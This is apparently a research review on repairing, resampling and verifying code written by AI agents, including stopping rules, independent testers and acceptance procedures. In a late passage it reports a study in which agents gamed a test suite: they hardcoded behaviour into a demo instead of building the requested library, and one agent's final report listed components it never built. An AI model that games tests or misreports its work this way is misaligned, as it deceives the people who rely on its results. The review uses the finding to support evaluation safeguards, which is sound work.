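A repair prompt usually contains the failed program, the test results and an instruction to try again. To find out which of these matters, İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, gave three very small models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) different parts of this prompt. The experiment used 290 model-problem pairs in which eight earlier programs had all failed. Each condition allowed four new programs, and a problem counted as solved only if one of them also passed tests that were not included in any prompt.

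| What the model saw besides the task | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 26 |
| Failed program and facts from running it | 26 |
| Only the instruction to try again | 23 |
| Only the facts | 15 |
| Failed program and generic advice | 11 |
| Failed program | 8 |

The facts were up to six tests that the program had failed, written out as inputs and outputs. The generic advice was a placebo with the same number of bullet points but no information about the failure. With the failed program in the prompt, the model solved 22 cases only with the facts and 7 only with the placebo, so information from the run was useful. Showing the model the failed program alone did harm, since resampling solved more than three times as many cases.

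However, the facts only made up for the harm of showing the program. They did not beat resampling, even though İşcan had picked cases in which eight independent attempts had already failed. The prompts with code were about three times as long as those without it, so length may explain part of the harm. In a separate sample of 60 cases, the placebo did slightly better than the facts, by three cases to one, which is too few to support a conclusion.

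Verma ran a similar experiment with somewhat larger models, using Qwen2.5-Coder on 378 short Python tasks with up to eight retries. The numbers are percentages of tasks solved:

| | Resampling | Failed program | Failed program and test output | The same, plus a written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3B | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7B | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

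Resampling did best at the two smaller model sizes and roughly tied at 7B. It also used the fewest output tokens at every size, while the written diagnosis took 2.5 to 5.5 times as many. Verma attributes the result to anchoring. A model given its failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when given only the task.

The two studies had different results for test output, which in Verma's experiment had no measurable benefit over telling the model only that its program had failed. The difference may be due to chance, or to İşcan's use of smaller models and only the hardest cases. In both studies, a failed program with no information about the failure was a bad prompt for a small model, and no form of feedback significantly beat resampling.

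*Contextual Drag* (2026) found that wrong drafts led reasoning models to make structurally similar errors, even when the prompt said the drafts were wrong. Cleaning up the context and fine-tuning the models each helped only partly.

A fresh start need not throw away everything, though. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, had a 7B model write programs for a simulated robot arm and gave it five retries on 252 failures. Editing the failed program recovered 21.4% of them, and resampling recovered 68.3%. New programs written with a few short instructions, such as to grasp the object before lifting it, recovered 85.3%. (The editing prompt differed in other ways too, so the old code may not be the only reason it did so badly.)

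Surprisingly, instructions triggered by a different kind of failure on the same task worked just as well as matching ones, so they seem to have been useful as general advice about the task. They can also be wrong. On a task where the arm had to hold a nut by its rim, advice to grasp objects at the centre cut recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%.

### Larger models

Neither İşcan nor Verma tested a model with more than 7 billion parameters, but Verma's results suggest that showing a model its failed program does less harm as models improve. It lowered the success rate by 13.8 percentage points for a model that solved 20% of tasks at the first attempt, but by only 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. A strong model's failed program is more likely to be nearly right and worth editing, which would explain the difference. Still, six configurations of small models are weak evidence of how a frontier model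 would behave.

The results for mid-sized models fit this trend. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, compared five rounds of repair with five independent samples on HumanEval:

| | Repair | Resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |

Repair did worse only with the smallest model. The gaps are four to six problems out of 164, and the two methods used different sampling settings, so the results are closer to a tie than a win for repair.

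Arimbur also concludes that repair always uses fewer tokens than resampling, reporting 112,000 against 231,000 for Llama 3.3 70B. But repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while resampling always drew all five samples. Each round of sampling took about 46,000 tokens. If around 83% of first samples were right, as in the repair runs, resampling that stopped at the first success would have needed only about 70,000 tokens, fewer than repair used.

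Resampling can solve more problems than a capable agent for the same money. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, tested models including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 216 programming contest problems, spending up to $2 per problem. Independent single-reply attempts solved more problems than one long agent run at every budget, and more than three agent runs with a third of the money each. Contest problems suit resampling because the problem statement contains everything the model needs. In a large repository, an agent has to explore before it can write anything, and paying for that exploration in every attempt may be expensive.

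Dong and Shigida also derive a rule for comparing methods. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and costs $c$, then $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. With a large enough budget, the best method is the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{-\ln(1-p)}{c}$$

Suppose a single reply costs $0.10 and succeeds 20% of the time, while an agent run costs $0.60 and succeeds 60% of the time. Single replies are the better buy, because six of them cost the same as one agent run and, if they are independent, at least one succeeds 74% of the time. Dividing −ln(1 − success rate) by cost gives 2.2 per dollar for single replies and 1.5 for agent runs.

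*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on frontier agents. It tested four agents, including Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, on 14 open-ended problems, such as making code run faster. Each session could use up to 100 million tokens, and an automatic evaluator scored each submission. Several agents at first improved faster than independent sampling would have, so continuing to work on the same solution was worthwhile. By the largest budgets, all four were improving more slowly than independent sampling would have.

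Liu and colleagues use the crossing point to decide when to restart. On one packing puzzle, this meant splitting the 100 million tokens into three sessions. The published ratings imply that the best result from three sessions would beat one long session about 82% of the time and would beat the best of ten short sessions about 89% of the time. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found an intermediate split best. With a 27B model, ten teams of ten agents beat 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 long tasks, and beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks used for that comparison.

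So the advice to resample immediately probably doesn't apply to frontier models, which seem able to build on their earlier work for quite a while. They do still appear to benefit from eventually starting again. But nobody has run the placebo comparison on a frontier model, and Liu and colleagues' tasks give credit for gradual improvement, so results could differ for a bug that is either fixed or not.

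### Every option needs a way to recognise the right program

Nearly all these experiments used real tests or an automatic scorer to decide when to stop or which attempt was best, but an agent that approves its own work has neither.

If each new program has a 40% chance of being right, five attempts with a perfect check would produce a right program 92% of the time. The check from the earlier worked example accepts 95% of right programs and 40% of wrong ones. If the loop stops at the first program this check accepts, the result is right only 61% of the time, and allowing 100 attempts would not improve on that. Starting again has the same limit, and so does repair unless it makes the later programs much better than the first.

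Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, measured how much selection matters. Five models each wrote three programs for 100 contest problems, and different rules then picked one program per problem from the same sets:

| | Correct, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 419 |
| The same model picks one of three | 376 |
| The same, but keep the first program if the model fails to pick | 437 |
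| Pick the program that passes the most public examples | 453 |

Three attempts gave worse results than one when the model chose among them. Most of the drop came from replies that contained no usable choice, which the harness can fix by keeping a program it already has. Even with that fix, choosing by a handful of public examples worked better than letting the model choose, and took less computation. Without examples, agreement among the candidates can serve as a rough substitute.

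A weak check also does harm by rejecting right programs. Let $p$ be the share of programs that are right before revision, $r$ the share of wrong ones that revision fixes, and $d$ the share of right ones that it breaks. Yang and colleagues point out that revision helps only if

$$(1-p)\,r > p\,d, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p < \frac{r}{r+d}$$

In a loop that revises only rejected programs, $p$ is the share of those programs that were already right. For *Reflexion* on MBPP in Python, $p$ was 59%, so revision would help only if the model fixed wrong programs at more than 1.4 times the rate at which it broke right ones. In Yang and colleagues' own tests on code, one round of critique and revision helped neither of the two models. One went from 99 right answers to 98, and the other stayed at 76.

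### A stopping rule

For an agent that writes and tests fairly small programs, the evidence supports a rule like this:

1. **Revise only for a reason that someone could check**, such as an error message, a failing test or a line that departs from the plan. If the model has only a vague doubt, keep the program and send it to an outside check. The support for this is the condition above and the number of right programs that *Reflexion* rejected.
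2. **Repair at most twice, and include the actual test output.** In Arimbur's experiments, two rounds gave 76% to 95% of the improvement that four rounds did. Undefined names were fixed about 77% of the time on HumanEval, but wrong outputs only about 45%, so a second repair is more promising after a crash than after a wrong answer. With a model of about 3 billion parameters or fewer, skip repair and resample.
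3. **Then clear the conversation and start again from the plan.** Adnan and Kuhn's results support this for small and mid-sized models, and Liu and colleagues' for long sessions with frontier agents. Leave out the old program. Short advice on how to do the task can stay if it is certain to apply.
4. **Stop after two fresh starts**, which makes nine programs in all. This is the least certain number. Verma found that returns were close to zero by the seventh retry, and with a weak check, late attempts mostly add wrong approvals.
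5. **Save every program, and let tests choose among them.** Yang and colleagues' comparison is good evidence for this. If no program passes, the harness should report an open failure and not submit the model's favourite.

These limits come mostly from experiments on short functions. A team whose agents work for hours can find its own limit by stopping trial runs at several lengths, grading them with hidden tests, and choosing the length with the highest value of $-\ln(1-p)/c$. If the agent approves its own work, $p$ should include only runs that were both correct and approved. The team should check the share of wrong approvals separately, because the formula doesn't count them.

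## Checks that do not rest on the author model's judgment

A stopping rule that lets tests decide is only as good as the tests, and an agent's own tests can share its misreading of the plan. It therefore helps to rank the available checks by how much they share with the model that wrote the code, from most to least:

| Check | What it still shares with the author model |
|---|---|
| The same model in a fresh context | Its training, the code and the wording of the plan |
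| A different model | The code, the wording of the plan and any mistakes both models tend to make |
| Tests written without sight of the code | The wording of the plan, and the training if the same model writes them |
| Agreement among separately written programs | The same |
| Hidden tests | Very little, unless the author model sees the results and works towards them |
| Human review | Very little, unless the reviewer relies on the author model's report |

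Reviewing the code in a fresh context removes self-attribution bias and requires only one extra call, and a second model finds partly different errors. But both reviewers still rely on reading the code, so they can accept an incorrect program that looks plausible. Tests and comparisons between programs check the code's behavior instead.

### A tester that never sees the source

After finding six ways in which agents' own tests fail, Hamdi and colleagues split their SimpleAgent harness into a coder and a tester. Both get the task description, but they have separate conversations. The coder writes the function and can run it at most three times before handing over a version. The tester receives that version as compiled Python, which it can run without seeing the source code. It writes tests from the task description, runs them, and sends the coder written feedback with the names of the failing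 tests. The coder never receives the test files.

The tester keeps its tests and reruns them on each new version, so it detects when a repair breaks something that used to work. It can also rewrite or delete tests. Only the tester can submit a program, and the harness accepts it only if at least one test exists and all tests pass.

The study tried GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in both roles, with 85 runs per pairing:

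| | Correct | Pass@3 | Pass^3 | Wrong, out of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, single pass | 82.4% | 93.5% | 68.8% | 15 |
| Astra codes, Fable tests | 92.9% | 97.6% | 88.8% | 6 |
| Fable, single pass | 87.1% | 93.5% | 79.4% | 11 |
| Fable codes, Astra tests | 88.2% | 91.8% | 84.7% | 10 |

The best scores in the study came when Astra coded and Fable tested. Every coder-tester run ended in a submission, so 7% of the accepted programs from this arrangement were wrong, compared with 12% when the two models swapped roles.

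It's not clear how much of the improvement came from the tester, because the models could not run code in a single pass. Astra produced nine more correct programs with a tester than without one. Kimi K3 also gained nine when it moved from a single pass to plain SimpleAgent, where it tested its own code. Nobody ran Astra or Fable alone in SimpleAgent, and no experiment has compared a coder-tester pair with a single agent using the same compute.

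The results for individual tasks are more revealing than the averages. Two of the 17 tasks require the model to write the formulas for the Specht triangle, an element used to calculate how plates bend, without any supplied code for it. Adding up both models' wrong programs gives:

| | Single pass | With a tester |
|---|---|---|
| The two Specht tasks | 15 of 20 wrong | 15 of 20 wrong |
| The other 15 tasks | 11 of 150 wrong | 1 of 150 wrong |

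Outside the Specht tasks, almost every error disappeared. On the Specht tasks, the testers approved a wrong program three times out of four, and the pairs did no better than the coders had without running anything. Both models had written flawless tests for the Specht formulas in another part of the study, but there the prompt told them which behaviour to test, while as testers they had to decide for themselves. So a tester from a different company can still miss the same thing as the coder.

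One run shows how a tester can help. Fable had to simulate a rubber-like material, and its first version matched an exact solution for uniform deformation to within about $10^{-11}$. A coder checking its own work might well have stopped there. Astra, the tester, tried other loads and meshes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. Its feedback led Fable to correct one part of the solver, which cut the failures to 4.

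Astra then shifted the object's whole boundary by the same amount. The interior should have moved with it, but one interior point was in the wrong place. Fable traced this to an incorrect derivative, and its third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the hidden evaluation. The shift test is only a generic consistency check, but a program that fails it is certainly wrong.

The 85 runs with Astra coding cost $65.72, or about 77 cents per program.

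### Agreement among separately written programs

A tester needs some idea of the right answer. When nobody has one, the tester can have several programs written separately and see whether they agree.

As a simple check, CodeScientist builds each experiment five times from the same plan and code examples. Jansen and colleagues found that the five programs often differ, because the model's output varies and each revision depends on the output of the previous one. A model then uses a short summary of each result to assess whether the results generally support the hypothesis.

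This check is weak because it compares the conclusions of the approved runs, not what the programs do. In the spelling experiment, two faithful programs could easily reach opposite conclusions, since each draws its own 200 questions. Running all the programs on the same questions and comparing the documents they return would be much more informative. The program that ignores its corrector would then return different documents from the faithful ones on the misspelled questions.

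Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this idea into a measurement. Incoherence is the chance that two separately generated programs for the same task give different outputs on the same input. If they do, at least one must be wrong. Let $E$ be the chance that a generated program gives a wrong output on a random input. Then

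$$P(\text{outputs differ}) \le P(\text{first wrong}) + P(\text{second wrong}) = 2E$$

so the error is at least half the incoherence. If pairs of programs disagree on 12% of inputs, the error is at least 6%, and nobody had to know a single right answer to establish that.

The bound holds, but the true error can be much larger. Across 16 models from 2025 and earlier, incoherence on MBPP averaged 12%, while error averaged 30%. With ten programs per task and about 1,000 inputs, disagreement among the programs exposed 69% of the MBPP tasks on which a model made errors, and 66% of those on HumanEval.

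More programs expose more errors, but the returns shrink quickly. These are the results for GPT-4o on MBPP:

| Programs per task | Tasks with errors exposed | Cost for the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | $1.76 |
| 5 | 64% | $4.40 |
| 10 | 72% | $8.81 |
| 50 | 81% | $43.95 |

The method raises no false alarms if each input has exactly one right output. This is often not true of research code, since two correct programs may use different random numbers or round differently. The programs then need the same random seed and an agreed tolerance for rounding differences.

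Disagreement among programs proves that something is wrong, but agreement is much weaker evidence that they are correct. If ten programs all make the same mistake, their incoherence is zero and their error can be 100%. On tasks where the ten programs never disagreed, the average error was 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval. Vague task descriptions may explain part of this, because they can lead the model to misread the task the same way in every program. In CodeScientist, all five programs for an idea also copy from the same code examples, so a bug in one example could appear in all five.

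### When the wrong programs outvote the right ones

A shared mistake can also mislead a majority vote. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExeCRE*, give the example of a shop coupon that is valid for orders of at least $25 with at least three items. Seven programs implement the rule. A, B and C are correct, D and E require more than $25, and F and G require more than three items:

| Order | A, B, C | D, E | F, G | Majority |
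|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25, five items | valid | invalid | valid | valid |
| $40, three items | valid | valid | invalid | valid |
| $25, three items | valid | invalid | invalid | invalid |

On the last order, four wrong programs outvote three right ones, although they are wrong for different reasons.

ExeCRE gives the programs unequal votes. It has a model write ten slow but simple solutions to a problem, runs them on hundreds of random inputs, and notes for each input which programs were in the majority. It then uses a statistical method that Dawid and Skene devised in 1979 for combining unreliable human labels. The method alternates between estimating which side was right on each input, given how reliable each program seems, and estimating how reliable each program is, given which side was right. Once the estimates settle, program $j$ gets the score

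$$\alpha_j = p_1\,P(j \text{ in majority} \mid \text{majority right}) + p_0\,P(j \text{ in minority} \mid \text{minority right})$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the estimated shares of inputs on which the majority and the minority were right. In the coupon example, A, B and C get clearly higher scores than the others. If the best program scores at least 0.95, ExeCRE adopts it as a reference and uses its outputs as the expected answers for new tests. Otherwise, it relies on the public examples alone.

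Dong and colleagues compared this with simply asking the model whether a reference program was correct. Their percentages for DeepSeek-V3.2 on LiveCodeBench imply these counts:

| | Right references adopted | Wrong references adopted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExeCRE | 77 of 112 | 12 of 61 | 3.5 |
| Asking the model | 49 of 110 | 3 of 72 | 11 |

ExeCRE adopted many more correct references, but any reference it adopted was more likely to be wrong. The direct question did surprisingly well, perhaps because simple, slow programs are easy to check by reading, though three errors are too few for a precise estimate. ExeCRE's reliability also depends on which model writes the references. About 12% of the references it adopted were wrong with GPT-5.2, and about half were wrong with the small LLaMA-3.1-8B.

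ExeCRE raised far fewer false alarms than an earlier approach in which a model judges the code. With GPT-5.2, the earlier approach flagged correct code on 113 of 182 problems, compared with 14 for ExeCRE. GPT-5.2 solved 63% of the problems in one attempt, 70% with the earlier approach and 73% with ExeCRE.

Dong and colleagues also checked whether shared mistakes undermine the method. When at least one reference was right and at least one was wrong, ExeCRE adopted a wrong one in 3% to 14% of cases, with no clear increase when the wrong programs agreed with one another. But this test leaves out problems on which all ten references were wrong, and if all ten make the same mistake, no weighting of the votes can reveal it.

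### The limits of outside tests

People wrote many of the hidden tests used as an oracle in the studies above, and those tests contain errors too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. Software engineers judged 34% of the tasks broken, an automated pipeline flagged 27%, and OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%. Some tests require details missing from the task description, so they reject correct code. Others check too little and let incomplete fixes pass, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9% of tasks.

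This affects some of the evidence on self-review, because Kaddour and colleagues graded patches with this benchmark's tests and may have counted some correct patches as wrong. Such errors probably don't explain the models' overconfidence, however. Even if the tests for 30 of the 100 tasks had rejected a correct patch, GPT-5.2-Codex would have solved 65% of the 100 tasks, still below the 73% it predicted.

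Good hidden tests can also fail to ensure that people get what they asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had two agents, running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rebuild a data table from one web framework in another, as a library that other programs could reuse. A set of 222 browser tests compared the new table's behaviour with the original's. Since a library does nothing until a program uses it, the tests ran against a small demo application.

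In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests and built real libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. In the other 12 runs, the agents could run the tests and read each test's name and result, but not its code. The agents used the tests in 11 of these runs, all of which ended with 221 or 222 passes.

In 7 of those 11 runs, however, at least one of four important parts of the library was missing or unused, and the agent had written the behaviour directly into the demo. One GPT-5.5 run produced a single file of 1,758 lines with no library, yet its final report listed the reusable parts it had supposedly built. This happened even when the instructions described the tests as a development aid and not the goal.

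To confirm the fault, Ma and colleagues replaced parts of the libraries with code that does nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed, so the demo was not using the library's resizing code. The same change to a properly connected library from Claude made 12 of the 29 tests fail. Replacing the spelling corrector with gibberish is the same kind of check.

The 222 tests were correct, and a faithful library would have passed them all, but they didn't check which code produced the behaviour. The study covers one task and two agents, so it can't show how common the problem is. It is still a good reason to keep some tests whose results the agent never sees, and to check the structure of the work separately.

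Code that passes good tests may still be unacceptable to its maintainers. For its *Research Update* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found that none could be merged without changes. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, and the staff estimated that these would take 26 minutes each to fix, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for a person to do the original task. One of the four got the core function wrong. The others mostly lacked tests, documentation or proper formatting.

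Four passing submissions is a small sample, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models released between 2024 and late 2025, along with 47 human patches that their projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and would have merged only 68% of the human ones. After adjusting for this, METR estimates that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

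These rejections don't show that half of the patches were wrong, because maintainers also rejected patches for poor style, which matters less for a one-off experiment, and the models had no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor would. Maintainers approved only 68% of the changes that their own projects had already accepted, so one person's verdict is a noisy final check.

### An acceptance procedure

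No check in this section is sufficient by itself, but they fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. For an agent that runs experiments, a reasonable order is this:

1. Fix the criteria before the run. A person writes down what each step of the plan should receive and pass on, the minimum sample size, and a result that would prove the program faulty. For the spelling experiment, that could be a score that stays the same when the corrector returns gibberish. This catches missing components and prevents the agent from adjusting the target to fit its results. It takes an expert's time on every experiment, and leaving it to the author model would bring back that model's reading of the plan.

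2. Have the harness record commands, exit codes, item counts and outputs where the agent cannot write. This exposes skipped data and unreported failures, and most of the cost is the initial engineering work.

3. Tie the submitted version to the tested one. The harness can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the code, settings and data files, when testing begins, and reject any submission with a different fingerprint. This prevents late, untested edits and costs almost nothing.

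4. Run independent tests. One set, written from the criteria by a tester without access to the source, can guide the coder's repairs. A smaller set stays hidden until the end, and its results never go back to the author model. The harness should also disable the component under test and confirm that the result changes. Together these catch wrong outputs and components that do nothing. At the finite element study's prices the tester adds well under a dollar per program, but disabling a component can mean paying for a second run of the experiment. If the agent gets another try after failing the hidden set, someone has to write a new one.

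5. Trace the key numbers to the runs that produced them. This catches invented and misattributed figures. Even with a claim checker, a person has to look up many of the numbers, so it is best to trace only those on which the conclusion depends.

6. Have people review a random sample of the accepted runs, along with any result that is surprising or important. They can catch a misread plan or a useless baseline, which may pass every earlier step. This is the most expensive step, and small samples prove little. If 30 randomly chosen runs all turn out to be right, the error share among accepted runs could still be almost 10%. Because reviewers are inconsistent, they should judge against the written criteria from step 1, and a second person should look at any run that the first one rejects.
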